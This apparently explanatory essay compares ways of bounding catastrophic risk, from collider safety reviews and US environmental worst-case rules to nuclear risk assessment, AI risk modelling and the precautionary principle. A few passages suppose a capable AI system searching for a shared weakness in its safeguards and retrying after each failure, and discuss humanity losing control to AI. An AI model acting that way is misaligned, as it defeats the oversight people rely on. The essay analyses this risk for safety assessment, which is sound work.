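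The laboratory asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a strangelet disaster could happen only if four conditions all held. Large strangelets must be stable, medium-sized ones must last long enough to grow, they must carry a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make them. They thought each condition unlikely or contrary to theory. They also estimated the relevant quantities for black holes and found them "absurdly small".

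Advances in string theory later overturned the theoretical assumptions behind Wilczek's assurance about black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). In some of the newer theories, gravity becomes strong at short distances, so a collider might produce tiny black holes after all. Setting each doubtful quantity to its worst value does not help if the theory that defines the quantities is in doubt.

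Cosmic rays offer evidence that does not depend so heavily on theory. These are nuclei and other particles that arrive from space, some of them with far more energy than any machine can supply. To compare them with a collider, physicists calculate the energy available in the collision. When a particle of energy *E* hits a stationary proton, whose rest energy *m* is 0.94 billion electronvolts, that energy is approximately

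√(2 × *E* × *m*)

For a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts, this gives a collision energy of about 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts, the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. In 2008 the LHC Safety Assessment Group, a panel of physicists convened by CERN, which owns the collider, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced as many such collisions on the Earth as about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would.

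### Why slow products needed another argument

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions proves little about slow, uncharged black holes that a collider might make. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light. An uncharged black hole made this way could pass through the Earth in about a twentieth of a second and barely interact with it. In a collider, two beams meet head on and their motion largely cancels out, so a few of the products might move more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second and stay inside the planet.

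Most physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assumed instead that they last forever, settle inside the Earth and swallow matter. They then worked through a range of theories of gravity. In some, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would burn out before it did any damage. In the others, it would grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, but the same black holes would also destroy white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars. A white dwarf has about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth, so it can stop even a fast-moving black hole made by a cosmic ray. Astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which rules out the dangerous theories without anyone needing to know which of the remaining ones is true.

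The strangelet argument had a similar problem. Jaffe and colleagues had relied on the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has been exposed to cosmic rays for billions of years. But a strangelet produced on the Moon would be moving fast and might break apart in collisions with lunar rock before it could do harm, whereas one created by colliding beams could be nearly at rest.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz got round this in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering collisions between heavy nuclei in open space. Some strangelets from those collisions would be slow, and newly forming stars would sweep them up. The strangelets would then make the stars explode, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but they acknowledged a possible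 exception. If strangelets were stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, they could destroy the Earth, but a star might hold a small converted core without exploding, which astronomers would find hard to notice. They considered such a coincidence extremely improbable, and added that someone can always invent a special hypothesis to defeat any argument about a form of matter that nobody fully understands.

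### How much survival proves

A record of harmless collisions can set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it cannot show that the probability is zero. Suppose *N* natural trials have occurred, each equivalent to a collider's whole programme and each with the same probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance that all of them pass safely is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−*pN*). If *pN* is greater than 3, that chance is below 5%, so a record with no catastrophes implies with 95% confidence that *p* is less than 3/*N*. For the hundred thousand trials on the Earth, the limit is 3 in 100,000.

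Even that is too generous, since a catastrophe would have left nobody to count the trials. If disasters destroyed 999 of a thousand inhabited planets, the people on the last one would look back on a perfect safety record, just as they would if disasters never happened. Evidence from distant stars avoids much of this problem, because people can watch a star explode and survive. It does not help with a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy observers before they could see it.

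In *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom proposed a correction based on when the Earth formed. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few of the places where later planets could have formed would still exist. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. If cosmic rays cause at least a thousand times as many collisions of a given kind as an accelerator does, the accelerator adds a risk of less than one in a trillion a year.

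### Kent's multiplication

A small probability can still be unacceptable when it applies to everyone alive. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, took the bounds that the RHIC physicists had published and multiplied them by a world population of six billion:

| Published bound on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz: 2 in 100 million | 120 |
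| Most cautious bound of the Brookhaven reviewers: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

No laboratory could win approval for an experiment by promising that it would kill no more than 120 people on average. Kent compared the bounds with radiation safety rules for the public and argued that consistency with those rules would require a chance of catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if society gave no weight to future generations. A chance of one in a trillion a year would be a thousand times too high. If society gave weight to future people and had some aversion to large disasters, the acceptable chance could be many orders of magnitude lower.

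These numbers are upper limits, not forecasts. The true chance may well be zero, and Dar, De Rújula and Heinz expected it to be far below their own bound. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to judge whether the bound itself is acceptable, and accepting 2 in 100 million means accepting up to 120 expected deaths. Kent's objection concerned the third requirement of a bounding argument, that *B* must lie below the tolerable level *L*. The physicists had worked hard on *B* and given little thought to *L*. Kent notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Brookhaven reviewers changed their position in a later version of their paper, declining to say what level of risk was acceptable and acknowledging that unlucky properties of strangelets could invalidate all the bounds drawn from observation.

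### What an AI version would need

The nitrogen calculation depended on well-tested physical laws and a short list of reactions. Energy has to come from somewhere, so a fire that loses more than it gains goes out. Hawkins and colleagues stressed that the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which the result depends on, was among the best understood effects in physics. The list of reactions was short because air contains only a few elements, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report still omitted one, in which neutrons from nuclear bombs turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could not ignite the air, but an overlooked reaction in lithium made the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 far more powerful than its designers expected.

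To make the same argument about an unbuilt AI system, an assessor would need an equivalent of the energy balance, a quantity that a catastrophe must use up and that the system cannot get enough of. They would also need a complete list of the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, with a defensible worst value for each. An AI system can act through software, money, laboratories and persuasion, and may find routes that nobody has thought to list.

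The cosmic-ray argument would be even harder to apply to AI, because it relies on nature having already produced collisions more violent than those in a particle collider. Earlier AI models are generally less capable than the one a developer is about to train, so their record cannot show that a more capable one is safe. Human beings are perhaps the closest substitute. Ambitious people and organisations have competed for power for thousands of years without destroying the species, but they cannot copy themselves or work at the speed of a computer.

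*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nevertheless uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. Tegmark has put his own estimate above 90%, about 300,000 times the threshold that Buck attributed to Compton.

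The Compton constant is an estimate because it depends on judgements about how the AI race will go and how well people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Setting each of these to its most dangerous value would give 100%, since no known law rules out a catastrophe.

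## The case for credible evidence and probabilities instead of the worst case

The physicists could set each doubtful quantity to its most dangerous value because the laws of physics limited how dangerous it could be. In most decisions nobody knows the most dangerous value, and critics argue that a worst case then misleads the people who rely on it. They want assessors to describe the harms that evidence supports and estimate how likely each one is. American officials moved away from worst cases in environmental law and nuclear safety, with mixed results.

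### How a worst case can mislead

Suppose an official is assessing an oil port. A tanker could run aground and lose its cargo. A storm could also keep the clean-up boats in harbour, and a second tanker could hit the first. Each addition makes the case worse. In the notation used earlier, adding a possibility to *T* can raise *B* but never lower it. Unless something physical caps the harm, as the steel wall of the storage tank did, the bound depends on how long the assessor keeps thinking of things that could go wrong.

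A worst case also doesn't show how likely the harm is. If a spill at either of two ports would cost $1 billion, the ports have the same worst case. But if the yearly chance of a spill is 1 in 50 at one port and 1 in 50,000 at the other, the average yearly losses are $20 million and $20,000. A government that can afford to protect only one port needs those probabilities to choose between them.

Preparing for the worst case can also draw money away from more probable harms. For example, a chemical plant's fumes might kill two people a year. The plant might also have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of exploding and killing 1,000 people, an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A filter that halved the deaths from fumes would save one life a year, 100 times as many as removing the risk of an explosion. An official who looked only at the worst case would pay to prevent the explosion first.

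These calculations can also weigh against taking a risk. Kent used the same multiplication to argue that a tiny chance of destroying the Earth was too large. But the calculations require probabilities that somebody has good reason to believe.

### The American rule of 1978

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them and to publish the findings in an environmental impact statement. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency that has described the damage honestly may still go ahead.

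In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued binding rules on how to write environmental impact statements. One rule dealt with missing information about serious harms. An agency had to disclose the gap, and if the facts were essential and not exorbitantly expensive to obtain, it had to find them. If they cost too much or could not be obtained with existing science, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If the agency still wanted to proceed, the Council required it to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable that case was.

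In 1981 the Council explained the rule with the example of a plant that draws in young fish with its cooling water. If the agency doesn't know how many fish the plant would kill, it must consider that the whole local fishery might be lost. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) cites this example in a detailed argument against the rule.

In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit became the first appeals court to interpret the rule, which it applied to a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. According to the opinion, tankers averaging 50,000 tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay, and the new port would admit supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. Nearly all of the Texas commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay.

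The Army Corps of Engineers, which issued the permits, had estimated that a major spill would be no more likely than before, because bigger ships would make fewer trips. It then modelled an average spill over 24 hours and concluded that any substantial spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The trial judge noticed that a model this limited could not support a claim about all substantial spills, but still approved the impact statement.

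The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a study of what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo, and the appeals court agreed. Such a loss was very unlikely, but Masterman reports that everyone in the case accepted that it could happen. The court called the port "precisely the type of situation" that the rule was for, according to McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*. It reversed the decision to grant the permits (Environmental Law Reporter, *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, 1983). The worst-case rule filled a real gap in this case, because the Corps had studied how often spills would happen but not the largest possible spill, and the largest new ship would be more than six times the size of the average old one.

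The rule faced a harder test when the Bureau of Land Management sprayed herbicides on forests in Oregon, because scientists did not know what level of exposure was safe. In 1983, in Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays v. Clark, or SOCATS, the appeals court for the western states stopped the spraying until the Bureau wrote a worst-case analysis. The Bureau argued that it had to consider only probable effects. The court replied that the worst case and its probability were separate questions, and that the Bureau had to answer both.

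The Bureau wrote an analysis, which the same court rejected as inadequate in 1984. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the herbicides, and the Bureau insisted that no credible data showed they could cause cancer at any dose. The court still told the Bureau to assume that they did, and to discuss the likelihood afterwards. Everyone in the Galveston case had agreed on how the disaster could happen, but in Oregon the court made the Bureau begin with a disaster that the Bureau considered guesswork.

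### Why the Council repealed it

The Council first tried to repair the rule by proposing, in August 1983, that agencies analyse a worst case only if its probability passed a threshold. Critics pointed out that this would exclude rare catastrophes, the main reason for having the rule, and the Council withdrew the proposal six months later.

The Council then asked the public for advice and received 161 replies. Most objected to the worst-case requirement but accepted that agencies had to deal with missing information somehow. The Council set out its reasons in the Federal Register (1985), noting that someone can always imagine a worse case by adding another variable. It cited the psychologist and risk expert Paul Slovic, who wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". It also said that lawsuits were making agencies spend time and money on studies that decision-makers did not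 find useful, and gave the herbicide ruling as an example of pure conjecture.

Masterman adds that worst-case studies might weaken environmental protection, because officials could reasonably ignore a disaster scenario that they knew to be guesswork.

The final version appeared in the Federal Register (1986). An agency that could not obtain important facts now had to disclose this, explain why the facts mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views, and evaluate the harm by generally accepted scientific methods. Agencies still had to evaluate catastrophic effects of low probability, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture. A total cargo loss at Galveston would pass this test easily, but cancer from the herbicides might not.

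Some commenters asked the Council to make agencies state how probable each harm was. It declined, but encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures. It also declined to require formal risk assessment, because agencies dealt with such different problems. The old rule had required some indication of probability. The reform replaced the worst case with credible evidence and left probabilities to the agencies' discretion.

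The western appeals court still demanded worst cases, reasoning that the 1978 rule had only written down what earlier judges required. In one case the Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort for up to 8,200 skiers on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, but lacked information about how the resort would affect a herd of mule deer. The court ordered the Service to do a worst-case analysis if it could not obtain that information.

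The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in May 1989. It held that earlier court decisions had required agencies to describe uncertain effects but had not required any particular method. It also held that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis and that the Council had good reasons for changing its rule.

### The defence of the old rule

Five weeks before that judgment, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. Exxon pointed out that this was the first such accident in some nine thousand tanker passages through the sound. Tutchton (1989), in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, drew the opposite lesson from that record, because the authorities had been completely unprepared for a spill of this size. Even a chance of 1 in 9,000 per passage would mean an average of one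 such spill a decade at a port with 900 passages a year.

Tutchton argued that the Council had dropped the rule because it worked. Agencies disliked admitting in public that a dam might ruin a famous fishing river or that a resort might kill half a deer herd, and opponents used these admissions in court. The replies to the Council's consultation are consistent with this account. Of the 161 replies, 68 came from businesses, 23 from federal agencies and 33 from public interest groups. The complaints may still have been right, because a rule can be both inconvenient and badly designed.

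Nicholas Yost, the Council's former general counsel, had led the drafting of the 1978 rules. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) defended the rule as one for rare but important circumstances. In a passage that Tutchton quotes, he argued that if a nuclear plant had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, nobody would build it or need a special analysis to decide. People keep nuclear plants out of city centres because of what could happen there, however improbable.

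This argument answers the objection about likelihood better than the objection that there is always a worse case. A planner can move a reactor away from a city at moderate cost, and this helps against every large accident, so the planner doesn't need to identify the worst one. It is harder to know what to do about a worst case when the only precaution is to abandon the project.

The argument revived after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Flatt (2012), in *The "Worst Case" May be the Best*, partly blamed regulators for not considering what a spill of that size could do, and argued that the Act still required them to. Aagaard, in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, called the American law on uncertainty largely ad hoc and lacking in rigour. The 1986 wording had not settled how much evidence makes a disaster credible, and nor had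 anything after it.

### What American agencies must still do

The 1986 rule is no longer in force either. President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that the Council had relied on for its power to make binding rules. The Council concluded that it lacked authority without the order and removed every version of its regulations (Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The removal became final on 8 January 2026.

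The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969) itself remains, and in its current form it requires a detailed statement on a major project's "reasonably foreseeable" effects, unavoidable harms, feasible alternatives, and any irreversible use of federal resources. Agencies must use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of the analysis. When deciding how thorough a review to carry out, they need not commission new research unless it is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and delay are reasonable. If an agency does not know whether an effect will be significant, it generally writes a shorter document, of no more than 75 pages, to find out whether a full statement is necessary.

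Unlike the 1986 rule, the Act does not state that a foreseeable effect can be a low-probability catastrophe. Older court decisions fill part of the gap. Masterman cites a 1970s decision in which the judges accepted that a chance can be too small to deserve attention, but warned that a low probability is no reason to ignore the consequences altogether. Agencies also have their own procedures, and the Council has recommended that they voluntarily follow its old rules, according to Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ*.

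Judges are now less likely to intervene, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to defer to any reasonable agency decision about what to study. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to an oil-producing region. The agency had left out the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, because it had no power over either, and the Court accepted this. If a regulator applied the same principle to AI, a developer could leave much of what other companies might later do with its model out of its assessment.

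### From the maximum credible accident to probabilities

Nuclear regulators had the same argument earlier. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission judged a proposed reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident the commission's experts found believable, usually a break in the largest cooling pipe. The owner had to show that the plant could cope with this accident, and had to own enough land around it that nobody at the boundary would receive more than a set dose of radiation in the first two hours. The experts assumed that much of the radioactive material would escape from the fuel, but that the containment building would stay intact.

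WASH-740, a 1957 report for the Commission, dropped that last assumption. It considered a reactor 30 miles from a large city that released half of its radioactive material in unfavourable weather, and estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The probability of such an accident could not be calculated, and experts consulted for the report gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. In the mid-1960s the Commission had the study redone for larger reactors, and the possible deaths rose to about 45,000. It did not release the results until 1973.

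The public and the licensing staff therefore had two very different worst cases for the same technology, and neither helped much in deciding which parts of a reactor to improve.

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed an alternative in 1967. He saw no logical way to divide accidents into credible and incredible ones, because an "incredible" accident is often a combination of ordinary failures. He drew a line on a graph of the frequency of radioactive releases against their size. Engineers would place every accident they could identify on the graph and reduce the frequency or size of any that fell above the line. The line was steep, so a release ten times larger had to be more than ten times rarer.

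The American engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first full probabilistic risk assessment, published in 1975 as WASH-1400. The method starts with something that might go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system then works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail once in every 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent and together are enough to melt the reactor core, this sequence melts the core about once in 100,000 years. Rasmussen's team added up the frequencies of many such sequences for two reactors and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 years of operation.

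In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in that figure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary in January 1979.

Two months later, a pump stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down normally, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though the containment held and little radiation got out.

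The accident at Three Mile Island supported the critics of worst-case analysis. Regulators had concentrated on a break in the largest pipe, while Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the total risk. A plant that could survive the maximum credible accident came close to disaster because of a faulty valve and a series of operator errors.

Three Mile Island also cast doubt on the team's numbers. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by that point was about 1 in 40. A single event cannot refute the estimate, and the reactor was a different design from the two the team had studied. Still, the team's ranking of the dangers had proved more reliable than its overall estimate.

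Since 1995, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy has been to use probabilities alongside its older practice of designing plants with several layers of protection to withstand specified accidents.

### The reasonable worst case

As a compromise, British emergency planners describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk on the national register, such as a flood or a cyberattack. This is the worst version that is still plausible after they discard the highly unlikely ones. They then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do, and place it on a chart beside the others. This lets them prepare enough hospital beds or sandbags for that scenario without preparing for everything.

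The Covid-19 pandemic showed that a worst case judged "reasonable" can be far too mild. Britain's 2017 risk register included a severe scenario for pandemic influenza, with hundreds of thousands of deaths. For a new infectious disease other than influenza, it suggested several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. More than 200,000 people in Britain died with Covid-19. In 2024 the public inquiry criticised the government for relying on single scenarios instead of a range, and for planning to cope with deaths more than to prevent them.

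Officials had discarded the scenario that occurred. If they had kept a wider range of scenarios and given each a likelihood, they might still have considered a large outbreak improbable, but they would have had to write down how likely they thought it was.

### Estimating the risk from AI

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Under its method, the assessor chooses a specific scenario, such as criminals using a model to extort money from hospitals, and breaks it into quantities that people can estimate. The assessor works out the risk without AI, then picks measurable signs of a model's ability, such as scores on a hacking test, and asks experts how a given score would change each quantity. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and combines them. The result is a statement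 such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage will exceed this amount in a year".

The following figures are invented, but they show how the pieces fit together.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks by each group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $108 million |

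No single quantity more than doubles, but the expected damage rises more than fivefold. A worst-case analysis would have focused on the most destructive single attack and could have missed this increase. The table also shows where a safeguard would help most. If the developer could prevent the model from speeding up attacks, each group would again manage only 10 a year, and the expected damage would fall to $54 million.

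The SaferAI team built nine such models of cyberattacks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes another framework, which suits cases with less data. Assessors work forward from a system's features, such as its knowledge and tools, to the harm it might cause, and backward from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then assign each path a broad band of likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind those ratings.

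### Guesses about systems that nobody has built

The main objection to these methods is that the probabilities are guesses. Rasmussen's engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, but an assessor of an unbuilt AI system has no such records. The cyberattack models partly avoid this problem, because criminals already attack hospitals and investigators can count the attacks. There is no similar count for an AI system escaping human control. The method also depends on test scores, which an unbuilt model does not have. An assessor could forecast the scores, but OpenAI's models improved abruptly at hacking once they passed a certain level of general performance, so an expert who expected steady progress would have underestimated the risk.

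Defenders of probabilities can reply that worst-case analysis involves guessing too. Anyone who leaves out an outcome as "pure conjecture" has judged it to be very improbable, usually without giving a number that others could dispute. A rough estimate may also be good enough. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and people will tolerate 1 in a million, the risk is too high whichever expert is right. Rough estimates are least useful when their range includes the tolerable level, which is likely for a system whose abilities are unknown.

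Another objection is that multiplying failure probabilities assumes the failures are independent. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against a dangerous action by its model, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If one cause can disable them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100, ten thousand times greater. Nuclear engineers learned this in March 1975, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled many safety systems at once.

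A capable AI system that pursued a goal its developers did not want might look for a weakness that the safeguards had in common, and try again after each failure. The candle accident involved no such search, and neither does a pump failure. Even without learning from its failures, a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. A system that did learn could do better.

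Cipher designers have long faced opponents of this kind. They assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key, rather than estimating how likely the attacker is to discover how the cipher works, and then calculate the chance of guessing the key. An assessor could similarly assume that an AI system will search for a weakness and find any that exists, and estimate only the probability that a weakness exists.

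## The case for not building when no limit on harm can be shown

When nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster, in many fields a builder may go ahead unless someone else shows that the project is dangerous. Defenders of strict precaution would reverse this for projects that might cause a catastrophe. They would require the builder to show a limit on the harm before starting. In the notation used earlier, a builder who cannot produce a bound *B* would have to wait, as would one whose *B* is above the tolerable level *L*.

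Proponents of not building apply this rule only to hazards with no known upper limit on harm. A car crash can kill only the people near it, so millions of people can drive and insurers can pay for the crashes out of premiums. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, distinguishes risks like this, which have a known upper limit, from risks of ruin, which do not. Insurance cannot work for a loss that leaves no survivors to pay for it.

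### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, some much more demanding than others. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection, but it can still refuse to act for other reasons, such as the expense. Principle 15 does not specify who has to prove what.

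In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, people should take precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the cause, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the activity. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, wrote in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

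A precautionary burden of proof requires the proponent of an activity to show that it is safe up to some standard of evidence, whereas the older approach required opponents to show danger up to some standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats it as a misconception that the proponent must prove safety with certainty, which nobody can do and which would stop almost everything. Shifting the burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, but one that can sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to know.

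The philosopher Neil Manson found that all these versions share three parts: a damage condition (the kind of harm), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm) and a remedy (what they should then do).

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use the doubt to postpone cost-effective protection |
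| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Strict precaution about catastrophes | Catastrophe | Nobody has shown a limit on the harm | Do not build until somebody does |

Chemical regulators already apply a mild form of the third rule. They find the dose that laboratory animals tolerate and usually divide it by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people, and between one person and another. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. Until better evidence arrives, regulators act as if people might be 100 times more sensitive than rats, without believing that they are. But this method starts from an animal test, and there is no comparable test for an AI system that hasn't been built.

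### When to choose by the worst outcome

Philosophers have tried to work out when such caution is rational. The simplest candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which maximin is a poor way to decide. Its figures can be read as a farmer's harvests, in tonnes, from two crops.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Worst outcome |
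|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Crop B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

A farmer who followed maximin would plant crop A, giving up 8 tonnes in a wet year to gain 1 tonne in a dry year. If 99 years in 100 are wet, crop A averages 6.99 tonnes and crop B averages 14.9. The choice makes sense only if the farmer would starve on 5 tonnes but not on 6.

Maximin does better under special conditions. The philosopher John Rawls used it to argue about justice, asking what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Stephen Gardiner adapted his conditions in 2006 to defend what he called a core precautionary principle. People may reasonably use maximin when:

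1. they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. they care relatively little about what they could gain above the level that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The farmer's choice fails the first three conditions, but a decision about a possibly catastrophic AI system might meet all four. In the table below, 100 stands for life as it is now and 0 for human extinction.

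| | System turns out safe | System turns out dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Building offers a modest improvement on a life that is already acceptable, and risks everything. Suppose waiting is worth 100, building safely is worth 110, and disaster is worth 0. If the probability of disaster, *p*, is known, building is worth 110 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than waiting when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If credible estimates of *p* run from 1% to 50%, the averages don't show which choice is better, and the worst outcomes give people a reason to wait.

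Partial knowledge can make maximin unnecessary. *‘We simply do not know’* uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 10% to 20%. With that range, building would be worth between 88 and 99, so waiting is better whatever the exact probability. Someone who knew that *p* was below one in a million would build.

Other philosophers doubt that the precautionary principle should rest on ignorance of probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) grounds it in risk-avoidance, the idea that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. For example, someone might square the chance of success before multiplying it by the value of success. At a 5% chance of danger, building has an expected value of 104.5, but this person would value it at 0.95² × 110, or about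 99, and would wait. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for one rule and argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

A rule that counts missed opportunities can also lead to the opposite choice from maximin. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The treatment would harm the animals that drink the water (scored −5), but the death of the lake would be worse (−12). In his example, scientists disagree about whether the iron would work, the lake would recover without it, or the lake would die in any case.

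| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Regret is the difference between what people got and the best they could have had in the same circumstances. Maximin favours doing nothing, which Hansson regarded as the precautionary choice, while minimising the largest regret favours adding the iron. In the AI table both rules favour waiting, because the regret from building a dangerous system is 100 and the regret from forgoing a safe one is only 10. If a safe system were worth 1,000 instead of 110, the regret from waiting could be 900, and the rules would disagree. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on Gardiner's second condition, that the extra gains matter little.

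### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing". He argued that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all. For example, if officials release oil-digesting microbes to clean up a spill, the microbes could spread and do damage, but the oil will do damage if the officials leave it alone.

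In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the real case of golden rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, which led to deaths in poor countries. In 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit for growing it commercially until the authorities submitted proof that it was safe.

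Defenders reply that the objection assumes any risk triggers the principle, whereas most versions apply only to serious harms. The objection also assumes that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historical cases, such as asbestos, in which the danger lay mostly on one side. Gardiner's fourth condition excludes catastrophes that somebody has merely imagined, which makes it harder to invent a disaster for every option. Golden rice would be hard to stop under his principle, because its critics would need a realistic and unacceptable outcome to set against the children who go blind without it.

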